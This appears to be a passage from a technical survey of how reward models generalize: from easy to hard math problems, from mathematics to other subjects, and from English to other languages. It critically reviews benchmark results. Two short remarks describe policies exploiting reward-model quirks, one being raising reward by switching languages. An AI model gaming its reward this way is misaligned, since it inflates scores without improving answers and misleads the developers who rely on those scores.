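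The main reward model, trained on both step labels and final answers, judged 80% of steps and 74% of final answers correctly. Training on step labels alone gave the same accuracy on steps but only 64% on final answers. Training on final answers alone gave 64% on steps and 72% on final answers.

Reranking 1,024 solutions per problem brought the larger policy to 52.5% on the test. Majority voting among 256 solutions reached 43 to 46%, depending on the training data. Sun and colleagues also compared weighted voting with majority voting at equal numbers of solutions. Weighted voting again scored higher, and its lead was larger on the hard levels.

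Their results show that a reward model trained on no level 4 or 5 solutions can still improve the choice among them. The results don't establish the broader conclusion that reward models generalize from easy to hard problems better than policies do, which they attribute to checking a solution being easier than finding one. Majority voting works badly when most solutions are wrong, so a reward model has more room to help on hard problems. The smaller policy also lost nothing by training only on easy problems. It solved 12.2% of the hard ones, compared with 9.9% after training on all levels, and a second dataset gave 14.9% and 13.7%. It struggled with hard problems because it lacked ability, which better transfer would not have fixed.

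Reinforcement learning helped much less on hard problems. The table shows the 7-billion-weight policy before and after PPO.

| Starting data | Problems used in PPO | Reward | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | None | None | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| | Easy | Answer check | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| | All | Answer check | 42.0% | 10.7% |
| | All | Process reward model, plus answer check on easy problems | 45.4% | 14.9% |
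| MetaMath | None | None | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| | Easy | Answer check | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| | All | Answer check | 50.8% | 13.4% |
| | All | Process reward model, plus answer check on easy problems | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The process reward model produced the best policy from both starting points, but nearly all of the improvement was on easy problems. Of the test's hard problems, which number about 260, the policy solved seven more from the first starting point and three more from the second. Surprisingly, checking the answers to hard problems worked worse than using a reward model that had never trained on any. Perhaps the policy solved so few of them that the check gave it little to learn from.

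Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in code. They trained an outcome reward model on introductory programming problems and used it to pick one of 16 programs for each harder problem. On interview-level problems, this raised a 34-billion-parameter policy's success rate from 6.0% to 10.7%. At least one of the 16 programs worked for 18.3% of these problems, so the reward model picked a working program about 58% of the time when there was one.

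Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied language models that answer questions, not reward models. But one of their methods comes close to a scalar reward model. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a linear layer on 160 questions to score each answer option. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data easy data provides:

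gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

Training on easy data usually recovered 70 to 100% of the gap in accuracy on hard questions between training on no data and training on hard data. This held across science questions, trivia and school mathematics. Ten examples in a prompt were often enough, so Hase and colleagues think easy data mainly draws out knowledge the model already has. That would also explain why training on easy puzzles carried over to hard ones in GENIES.

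The effect weakens as the difference in difficulty grows. On college science questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap and examples from third grade recovered 57%. Easy data can still be the better choice when hard questions are difficult to label. In one test, easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions than hard data did when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

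### Finding the first error

Reranking can succeed even if a reward model misjudges many steps, since the model only has to favor the right answer overall. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a stricter test. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models, and experts marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. A model must find that step or recognize that the solution has no error. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and correct solutions, which is low if either accuracy is low. A model that was right on 90% of correct solutions but only 12% of flawed ones would score 21.

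| Model | Grade school (GSM8K) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The first three are process reward models, and the last two are general language models prompted to find the first error. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH contain the hardest problems.

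Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 70.8 on grade-school problems to 21.0 on Omni-MATH. A weak base model can't explain most of this fall, because the third model in the table is the same size, also comes from the Qwen2.5-Math family, and scored 44.3 on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues trained that model on the human step labels in PRM800K. The difference must come largely from the training or from how each model's scores are converted into judgments of right and wrong. Skywork's model outputs a number for each step, and Zheng and colleagues used the cutoff that worked best on the grade-school problems. A cutoff chosen on harder problems might have reduced the fall.

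The PRM800K model's fall from 68.2 to 44.3 is harder to interpret. Since o1-mini scores high, a capable enough model can find most of the errors, so ability probably plays a part. We can't tell how large a part, because the comparison doesn't include the same base model trained on step labels for olympiad problems. The labels may also be less reliable on hard problems. The first three experts agreed on 67% of the flawed grade-school solutions but on only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones, even with a reference solution.

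The way developers label steps also matters more as problems get harder. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an error in the grade-school set, compared with 51.8% in Omni-MATH. Math-Shepherd's labels measure whether a step leads to the right answer. On grade-school problems, that is nearly the same as whether the step is valid, but on olympiad problems it often isn't, so a model trained on such labels will approve flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that the type of label still matters on this benchmark. A reward model trained on machine-made pseudo-labels scored very low, and the best overall result came from a Qwen model with large-scale step supervision.

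### Grading olympiad proofs

Judging a proof means assessing its reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions that deserved between 0 and 7 points. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size.

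Two human experts' grades agreed at 0.76. No language model reached 0.70 agreement with the experts, even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. Research-level proofs normally don't come with a reference solution or marking scheme, so 0.53 is the more relevant figure for research, although new theorems differ from olympiad problems in many other ways.

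Ospanov and colleagues also tested whether reward models could choose among gradings. Four language models each graded every proof 16 times, and four reward models from 2024, two of them process reward models for mathematics, each picked the grading it scored highest. In 13 of the 16 pairings of language model and reward model, the picked grades agreed less well with the experts than the most common grades did. A written grading is an unfamiliar kind of response for these reward models, so the result doesn't show how well they would judge the proofs directly.

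A method without a reward model did better. The language model wrote a justification for each possible grade, then rated how fair the justifications were, making more attempts on the promising grades. Agreement for Qwen3.5-27B was 0.57, compared with 0.30 for majority voting.

Checking by language models is already good enough to be part of strong proof-writing systems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. It scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, but that score doesn't measure how much the checking contributed. The grading results also don't come from the strongest models of late 2026, and planted errors may be harder to notice than the ones models make.

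### From mathematics to law and biology

Harder mathematics still uses the same kind of reasoning as easier mathematics. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (*VersaPRM*, 2025) tested process reward models for mathematics on a wider range of subjects, using MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subject categories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, for up to 150 questions per category. The reward models then chose an answer by majority vote, with each solution weighted by its lowest step score.

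They then trained VersaPRM, starting from LlamaPRM800K, one of the mathematics reward models. For the training data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote about 84,000 solutions to other MMLU-Pro questions from all the categories. A larger Llama model, which was given the right answers, marked the first bad step in each solution. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary majority voting and the points each reward model added.

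| Subject | Majority voting | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| Biology | 75.4% | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | +0.7 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
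| Nine categories far from mathematics | 56.7% | +0.4 | +0.9 | +3.3 |

The mathematics models helped in chemistry and physics but barely in subjects far from mathematics. Weighted voting overstates their quality, because a reward model that gave every solution the same score would still match the majority vote. In best-of-N selection, where the reward model's scores alone determine the answer, the open mathematics models did not beat majority voting outside mathematics.

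Differences between single subjects are uncertain. VersaPRM's gain in law is about 11 or 12 questions, and its gain in history is about two.

LlamaPRM800K and VersaPRM share a base model, which could evidently support better judgments in law than the mathematics training produced. The problem was therefore partly a failure of transfer. The base model's ability also matters, since the same training gave worse results on a base model specialized in mathematics, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to its weaker general knowledge. Learning to check mathematics first gave no clear advantage in other subjects. A version they trained without that stage did about as well in those subjects, though worse in mathematics.

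VersaPRM's training and test questions come from the same collection, and the same language model wrote the solutions to both, so part of its gain could reflect familiarity with the format. To check this, Zeng and colleagues trained one model only on the mathematics questions in their data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The second did better, even in mathematics, so training on a variety of subjects helps beyond making the format familiar.

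Zeng and colleagues checked a sample of 90 solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the "no error" labels and 70% of the "error" labels. When they removed the right answer and the definitions of a bad step from the labeling prompt, agreement on the "no error" labels fell to 7%. The method therefore still needs questions with known answers.

### Steps or outcomes outside mathematics

VersaPRM scores steps, as the best mathematics reward models did at the time. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether scoring steps is the right choice for other subjects. They trained scalar and generative reward models to score either steps or outcomes, using the same base models and MMLU-Pro training questions.

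In mathematics, scalar models did better when they scored steps, and generative models beat scalar ones. Across the 14 categories of MMLU-Pro, the two scalar types were about equal, while generative outcome models did best and generative process models did worst. Generative outcome models also led on GPQA-Diamond, a separate set of graduate-level science questions, so their advantage isn't limited to MMLU-Pro. However, they took over 100 times as long as scalar models to score a solution.

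Lee and colleagues give two main explanations for the weakness of step scoring. One is that errors accumulate over long solutions. If a model has a 95% chance of approving each sound step, it approves a sound 5-step solution 77% of the time but a sound 30-step solution only 21% of the time. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the error of process models grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of outcome models stays bounded.

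The data support this for generative process models, which gained less over majority voting in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61 across subjects). For scalar process models the correlation was only −0.06, so solution length explains little of how much their gains varied across subjects.

Lee and colleagues add that step scoring penalizes solutions that recover from a mistake. They tested this on the *ProcessBench* solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, and process models did particularly badly. These solutions make up 15.3% of the total, and half of them come from Omni-MATH. Some may recover from the mistake, while others may reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. Zheng and colleagues count them all as flawed, so a process model that rejects them passes their test but fails Lee and colleagues' test, and which result matters depends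 on whether the developer wants a correct answer or a sound argument.

The other explanation is noise in the labels. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, scalar process models became much less accurate. Generative process models were less affected, so the researchers looked for another reason why these models failed outside mathematics. They had trained the generative models on judgments written by a language model, keeping only those that matched the labels. For process models, a judgment had to match on every step up to the first error, which rarely happened for long solutions. This left 94,000 judgments for process models and 172,000 for outcome models, and the process models' training data contained too few long solutions.

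Generative process models gained least in the categories where this filter distorted the lengths most. However, when Lee and colleagues improved the labels with a stronger model and relaxed the filter, it kept more judgments, but the distortion hardly shrank and accuracy did not improve. The filter is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the smaller gains. Their comparison supports choosing generative outcome models when the goal is a correct answer and computing time allows. It doesn't show that scoring steps is generally worse, since the scalar process and outcome models tied.

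*ContextPRM* (2025) still scores each step, but it takes only the question, the previous step and the current one as input, whereas an ordinary process model takes the question and all earlier steps. It learns whether the current step follows properly. GPT-4o-mini relabeled VersaPRM's training solutions for this purpose and placed the first error earlier than the original labels did in 43% of them.

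The resulting model beat majority voting by 6.5 points in the nine categories far from mathematics. The paper reports a 2.2-point gain for VersaPRM in those categories, but Zeng and colleagues reported 3.3 points with 16 solutions per question, so the size of the lead over VersaPRM is uncertain. In mathematics, ContextPRM was 2.2 points below VersaPRM. The new labels and the new input format each added about 1 point to VersaPRM's result in the nine categories when used alone, and 4.3 points when combined.

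The paper attributes the gain to a sense of logical coherence that works in any subject. Its evidence is that training on philosophy or psychology alone carried over to other subjects better than training on history or physics. But physics depends heavily on logical derivation, so this ranking fits the explanation poorly.

The labels also mark factual errors as bad steps, and some of the paper's own examples of success depend on facts. In one, a solution wrongly names biotin instead of riboflavin as the vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids. *ContextPRM* reports that its own model gave that step a score of 0.01, while VersaPRM gave it 0.98. Nothing in the previous step contradicts the claim about biotin, so spotting the mistake takes knowledge of biochemistry. The improvement in accuracy may well be real, but the explanation needs a test on solutions about invented facts, where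 only the connections between steps could reveal an error.

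## English-trained reward models in other languages

An answer that is better in English is usually still better in translation, so moving a reward model from English to Korean mostly changes how the prompt and answers are written. A move from mathematics to law, by contrast, changes the knowledge required to judge the answers. Developers would like reward models to transfer across languages because most preference pairs are in English and collecting them again in every language is expensive.

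English-trained reward models rank answers fairly well in widely used languages, but their score levels differ a great deal between languages. Correct ranking is therefore not enough for a developer who filters several languages with one score threshold, which works only if equally good answers get similar scores in every language.

### Improving a policy with a reward model from another language

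In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models in one language and used them to improve policies in another. One task was summarizing articles in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish or Vietnamese, with reward models trained on people's ratings of single summaries as good or bad. The other was chat in English, Spanish or Russian, with reward models trained on preference pairs. All the reward models started from language models with multilingual pretraining.

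The researchers then used the reward models in best-of-N, with 64 responses per prompt, or in PPO. Native or advanced speakers compared the resulting responses with those from the same policy without the reward model. The win rate is how often they preferred the new response, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task | Method | Policy's language | Reward model in the same language | Reward model in the other language |
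|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Best-of-N | English | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| | Best-of-N | Spanish | 69.0% | 67.4% |
| | PPO | English | 61.4% | 58.7% |
| | PPO | Spanish | 62.7% | 65.9% |
| Chat | Best-of-N | English | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| | Best-of-N | Spanish | 56.4% | 52.0% |

The "other language" is Spanish for English policies and English for Spanish ones. The margin of error is about 10 points for each best-of-N result, which is based on 100 comparisons, and about 6 points for each PPO result, which is based on 250. Within these margins, the two kinds of reward model did about equally well, and the English reward model may not have improved Spanish chat at all.

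PaLM-2-L, a large language model from Google, judged many more summaries. The English reward model was the better choice for best-of-N in all five other languages according to these judgments, even though it usually matched people's ratings less well.

| Language of the summaries | Accuracy on ratings, same-language model | Accuracy on ratings, English model | Win rate, same-language model | Win rate, English model |
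|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.0% | 62.2% | 52.3% | 56.4% |
| Spanish | 72.3% | 67.9% | 62.4% | 66.1% |
| Russian | 65.7% | 66.3% | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Turkish | 73.2% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Vietnamese | 71.3% | 70.8% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

The two measures can give different results because only accuracy on single ratings depends on how high the scores are. If the English model scored all German summaries too high by the same amount, it would match fewer ratings but still pick the same summary out of 64.

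Wu and colleagues suggest another reason for the English model's success. A German reward model may accidentally learn to give certain German words higher scores, which best-of-N or PPO can then exploit. An English reward model is less likely to have learned to score those words higher. To test this, they tried to predict reward scores from the words in each summary. The words explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored summaries in its own training language and 63% when it scored summaries in another. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to explain much of the English model's success.

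The English reward model also had more training data, about 14,000 ratings compared with 7,700 to 8,700 for each other language. Wu and colleagues note that how useful a language is as a source doesn't follow the amount of data. But the other five languages had nearly equal amounts, so their ranking is little evidence of whether the extra data helped English.

Some transfers failed. The Russian reward model made best-of-N summaries slightly worse in English and German, with win rates of 46.5% and 48.1% as judged by PaLM-2-L. The best source language also depended on the method. The Vietnamese reward model was one of the weakest for best-of-N, but with PPO it had the highest human-judged win rate for English summaries, 66.2%.

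### English pairs compared with translated pairs

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, so that each language had the same amount of data. They trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and tested the models on translations of *RewardBench*.

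| Test language | Llama, trained in test language | Llama, trained in English | Qwen, trained in test language | Qwen, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

English-trained models had the higher average in all eight comparisons, but in Korean and Chinese this depended heavily on the mathematics and code pairs. Without those pairs, the English-trained Llama model's lead in Korean shrinks from 4.3 points to 1.4, and in Chinese the English-trained models fall behind by 2.8 points with Llama and 1.8 with Qwen.

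English-trained reward models did especially badly on Chinese chat. The English-trained Llama model scored 54.7%, close to guessing, while the Chinese-trained one scored 68.7%. For Qwen, the scores were 58.7% and 69.8%. Llama models trained on Spanish, Italian or Korean scored 61 to 68% on the same test, so a lack of Chinese training pairs doesn't explain the low English-trained scores. The models apparently learned some preference from the English pairs that lowers their accuracy on Chinese chat. A larger Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had the same problem, scoring 55.0% after English training and 71.5% after Spanish training.

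### Does English training preserve more of the base model?

Hong and colleagues argue that the English advantage arises because a multilingual base model's internal representations already capture many languages well, and preference training in English disturbs them least.

To measure the disturbance, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and collected the five final internal states in a matrix. The matrix has five singular values, σ₁ to σ₅, which measure how much the states extend in each of five independent directions. With σ₁ as the largest, they calculated

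f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅).

If all five states are identical, f is 1. If they are equally long and at right angles to each other, all the singular values are equal and f is 0.2. The f of English-trained reward models was closest to the base model's, while that of Korean-trained ones moved furthest toward 1. The changes were larger for Llama, where English training also had a larger average advantage.

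However, a high f is not clearly a bad sign. A reward model that represented every translation of a passage identically would have an f of 1 and would transfer perfectly, giving all the translations the same score. Training would be harmful if it also made *different* passages look alike, but f would not show this because it compares only translations of the same passage. In Le and colleagues' experiments with ANCHOR, penalizing changes to internal states modestly improved transfer between English datasets, which offers some independent support for the general idea that such changes can hurt transfer.

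### Translation as another explanation

The English-trained models learned from the original text and the others from machine translations, so the training data differed in quality as well as language. Translation can garble code or remove the detail that made one response better. Poor translations could also explain why the Spanish- and Italian-trained Llama models scored 70.7% and 70.3% in Korean, while the Korean-trained one scored 67.3%. In Chinese, the Chinese-trained Llama model scored lowest of the five. Both results would be expected if the translator handled Spanish and Italian better than Korean and Chinese.

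This result also fits Hong and colleagues' explanation, because Korean training changed the internal states most. Training a model on English pairs that had been translated into Korean and back would help distinguish this explanation from translation errors. If that model did as badly as the Korean-trained one, translation errors would be the likely cause.

The tests were translations too, so any bias need not be toward English. They might favor models trained on translated text, which has a similar style. They also don't measure how well the models judge answers written directly in Korean, whether by Korean speakers or by a chatbot.

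Wu and colleagues' reward models avoid this problem because people rated the summaries in each language. In a separate test, the researchers translated the training data into the policy's language. This brought no benefit, at least for these languages. The average win rate across 30 language pairs was 57.5%, compared with 58.8% when they used the original reward model directly.

The advantage of English training also nearly disappears in a larger model. With the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, English training was 0.9 points worse than training in the test language for Spanish, 0.9 points better for Italian and 0.6 points better for Korean. At 3 billion weights, it had been better by 2.6 points for Spanish, 3.2 for Italian and 4.3 for Korean.

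*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for language models trained as judges in English, Spanish or Basque. Training in the test language worked best, but training in another language still beat no training. Together, these results suggest that when a developer has no pairs in the target language, English pairs are a good substitute and often work better than machine translations. They don't show that English pairs are better than good original pairs in the target language.

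English-trained reward models were also useful for training policies. Hong and colleagues sampled four answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 10,000 translated prompts and used a reward model to select the best and worst. They then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization. In Spanish, using the English-trained reward model raised the policy's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by 9.3 points, as judged by GPT-4o. In all four languages, the resulting policy did at least as well as one trained with the target-language reward model. The two tied in Chinese, even though the English-trained reward models had done badly on Chinese chat.

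### How far accuracy falls outside English

An English-trained reward model can be more accurate in Korean than a Korean-trained one and still be much less accurate than it is in English. Hong and colleagues also tested existing models on their translations of *RewardBench*.

| Model | Type | English | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | Scalar | 90.4% | 80.1% | 78.9% | 71.5% | 69.6% |
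| OffsetBias-8B | Scalar | 89.4% | 78.9% | 79.5% | 74.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 86.7% | 80.4% | 78.6% | 75.2% | 72.1% |
| Self-Taught-Llama-70B | Generative | 90.0% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 75.6% | 74.1% |

ArmoRM lost half of its advantage over guessing when the test changed from English to Chinese. GPT-4o, which handles Chinese well, also lost 14.6 points, so some of the loss probably comes from translations that damaged the test pairs.

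Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2025) also found that reward models were less accurate outside English. Their larger test, *M-RewardBench*, extended *RewardBench* to 23 languages, including English, with human-checked translations. Accuracy was higher when the translation was better and when more text was available in the language.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, ran four scalar reward models on this benchmark. The table gives each model's accuracy in English and in its worst language.

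| Reward model | Chat, English | Chat, worst language | Safety, English | Safety, worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | 98% | 90% (Chinese) | 92% | 80% (Greek, Hindi, Persian) |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 97% | 56% (Hebrew) | 90% | 75% (Hebrew) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 74% (Hebrew) | 93% | 79% (Arabic) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 70% (Japanese) | 93% | 77% (Ukrainian) |

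An accuracy of 56% in Hebrew chat is close to guessing, though Zhou and colleagues describe accuracy as uniformly high across languages. Choosing the worst of 22 languages exaggerates the typical loss. The samples also appear to be small, at about 100 pairs per language and category, but chance can't explain a drop from 97% to 56%. The base model may explain it, since both models that did worst in Hebrew chat start from Llama 3.1 8B, while the Qwen-based model scored 97% there.

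### Training in many languages

*MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training in many languages reduces the loss. The mR3 generative reward models were trained on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, covering chat, mathematics, code, general knowledge and safety. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the judgments that mR3 learned to imitate. Anugraha and colleagues discarded examples that a smaller version of that model could judge reliably.

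mR3 was compared with Qwen3 models that had not been trained as reward models and with R3, a similar set of reward models trained only on English. The tests were *RewardBench* in English, *M-RewardBench* in 23 languages and *MM-Eval* (2024), another benchmark for judges, in 18 languages.

| Qwen3 model | Training | English | 23 languages | 18 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | None | 88.0% | 84.5% | 80.1% |
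| | English (R3) | 87.5% | 84.6% | 79.4% |
| | 72 languages (mR3) | 89.7% | 87.6% | 82.6% |
| 8 billion weights | None | 88.8% | 86.6% | 82.0% |
| | English (R3) | 88.8% | 85.9% | 80.0% |
| | 72 languages (mR3) | 90.5% | 88.4% | 84.8% |
| 14 billion weights | None | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| | English (R3) | 91.0% | 88.1% | 84.0% |
| | 72 languages (mR3) | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% |

These gaps between English and other languages are much smaller than in Hong and colleagues' tests. Even without reward training, the largest Qwen3 model scored only about 1 point lower across 23 languages than in English. Newer base models and better translations may both have helped. But an average over 23 mostly well-resourced languages can hide a large failure in one of them.

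The multilingual mR3 models scored 1 to 3 points higher than the English-trained R3 models on the 23-language test and 2 to 5 points higher on the 18-language test. Anugraha and colleagues attribute the gains to the multilingual data, but R3 had only 4,000 or 14,000 training examples, so mR3 may have done better partly because it had more data. Training on 100,000 English examples selected in the same way would show how much the other languages contributed.

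mR3 was most accurate when its instructions and reasoning were both in English, even when it judged answers in other languages. It was less accurate when it reasoned in the language of the answers, but training improved this approach the most. Reasoning in that language may be worth a small loss of accuracy if users need to read the explanation.

### Languages the base model barely knows

Transfer mostly fails for languages with very little text online. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama-based reward models on Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four languages of India. They translated three English preference datasets and corrected the translations by hand. Average accuracy across the datasets, languages and reward models was about 53%, barely better than guessing.

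In one example, a user asks how to hotwire a car. The larger reward model scored the safe answer above the unsafe one in English and Hindi. In Bodo, it scored the unsafe answer higher, at −2.45 compared with −3.64 for the safe one.

Ghosal and colleagues improved accuracy without retraining the reward model, by adding examples to the prompt. A separate program, the retriever, finds pairs of good and bad answers in related languages with more text, such as Hindi and Bengali. The method, RELIC, trains the retriever as follows:

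1. Take an answer in the target language that someone has labeled good or bad.
2. Find 25 similar good answers and 25 similar bad ones in a related language, and form all possible pairs of one good and one bad answer.
3. Add each pair to the prompt in turn and have the reward model score the target-language answer.
4. If that answer is good, train the retriever to select the pair that raised its score most. If it is bad, train the retriever to select the pair that lowered its score most.

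The table shows the larger reward model's accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. EPR is an earlier method that also trains a retriever.

| Language | No examples | EPR | RELIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% | 58.7% | 64.3% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 46.7% | 67.9% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% | 54.2% | 62.8% |
| Odia | 62.5% | 71.7% | 77.7% |

Across all three datasets and both reward models, RELIC raised average accuracy from about 53% to 65%. This gain may come partly from the retriever's choice of examples rather than from the reward model judging these languages better. At test time, the retriever processes each answer separately and can select different examples for the two answers in a pair. It was trained to raise the scores of good answers and lower those of bad ones, so its selections may already reflect which answer is better. This training used labeled answers in the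 target language, so RELIC still needs some target-language data.

It would help to settle this if both answers in a pair used the same examples, and if a simple classifier were trained on the same labels and its accuracy compared with RELIC's. Training a reward model from the same Llama base on Bodo pairs would also show whether the base model knows enough Bodo to do better.

### The same answer gets different scores

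Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how high the scores are, so Zhou and colleagues also compared the scores of the same responses in 23 languages. They used only the rejected responses from *RewardBench* and its translations.

After each reward model's scores were rescaled to a common scale, Greek had the highest average, at 0.54, and English had the lowest, at −0.54. Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi were also near the top. The rank correlation between these averages and each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was −0.81, where −1 would mean that scores always rose as the amount of text fell. Indonesian was one exception, with a low average despite having less text than most of the other languages.

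This pattern has large effects when a developer uses the same threshold for all languages. For each reward model and category, Zhou and colleagues set a threshold that about half of the responses passed. On safety prompts, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B accepted 23% of the dispreferred responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian. Its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so it would appear to work well in both on an ordinary test.

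One of these prompts is "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The chosen response challenges the premise and the rejected one accepts it. The reward model ranks them correctly in both languages, but it scores the rejected response −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

Zhou and colleagues report gaps of up to 43 points between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates. That figure appears to be an average over the four reward models, and it comes from Chat Hard prompts, where reward models often misjudge pairs. The gap still reached 34 points in cases where pairwise accuracy was above 95%, which is better evidence that high accuracy can hide a large gap.

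### Generous scores or missed faults?

Zhou and colleagues scored only rejected responses, so the higher scores they found in Greek and Hebrew may not extend to good responses. Reward models may instead detect fewer faults in languages they handle less well, which would raise the scores of bad responses. They might also detect fewer strengths and score good responses too low. Some of the data fit this explanation. After the researchers subtracted each language's average, scores varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. Scoring the chosen responses too would show whether all scores rise or the scores of good and bad responses move closer together. In both cases, more bad answers in these languages would pass a filter.

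Bradley–Terry training allows such differences because it doesn't fix the overall score level for each prompt, and a translated prompt is a different prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, since it doesn't predict higher scores for languages with less text. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked language models for ratings from 1 to 5. Averaged over four such judges, the same responses got 3.71 in Hindi and 3.20 in Italian. With GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B as judges, acceptance rates differed by 14 to 33 points between languages.

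### The link with uncertainty

Zhou and colleagues suggest that models give higher scores when they are less certain what good text looks like in a language. Their main measure of uncertainty is how surprising a response is to the base model:

surprise = −Σ log P(token | instruction and earlier tokens).

The sum includes all tokens in the response. Across the 23 languages, average surprise and average reward had a rank correlation of 0.81 when the researchers combined all four reward models. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.67.

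This measure depends heavily on the number of tokens. Llama splits Hebrew into many more tokens than English, so the total surprise is 2.6 times as high in Hebrew, but the average per token is almost the same (34.0 and 33.5). Zhou and colleagues argue that the total is the right measure, because dividing by the number of tokens hides the model's difficulty with the language. But reward models often favor longer responses. If that preference depends on the number of tokens, they could score Hebrew higher without being any less certain about it.

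The per-token averages also look too high. A model that guessed evenly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would average about 12 with natural logarithms, so values near 34 suggest a calculation or labeling error.

Measures that don't use token probabilities give better support. URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B predicts five qualities of a response separately, and the disagreement among these predictions correlated at 0.73 with the model's average scores by language. For two of the prompted judges, Zhou and colleagues sampled five written judgments per response and measured how much their meanings differed. These differences correlated with the ratings at 0.68 and 0.65.

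Uncertainty leaves much of the pattern unexplained. In 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and category, knowing the language of a response improved predictions of its score even after accounting for surprise. The improvement was usually small, but for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on Chat Hard prompts, adding language raised the share of variation explained from 1% to 21%.

If uncertainty alone raised scores, more surprising responses should also score higher within a single language. On Chat Hard prompts, BTRM-Qwen-2-7B did score them higher in all 23 languages, but URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored them lower in all 23. Something about the language itself therefore seems to affect the scores, but Zhou and colleagues don't identify what.

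They also warn that a policy could learn to raise its reward by switching languages. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they translated both the prompt and the response. A policy in training can change only its response, and a reward model might penalize a Hindi answer to an English question. For filtering, separate thresholds for each language considerably reduce the differences in acceptance rates but are not a complete fix.

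## Judgments of harm on new topics and borderline requests

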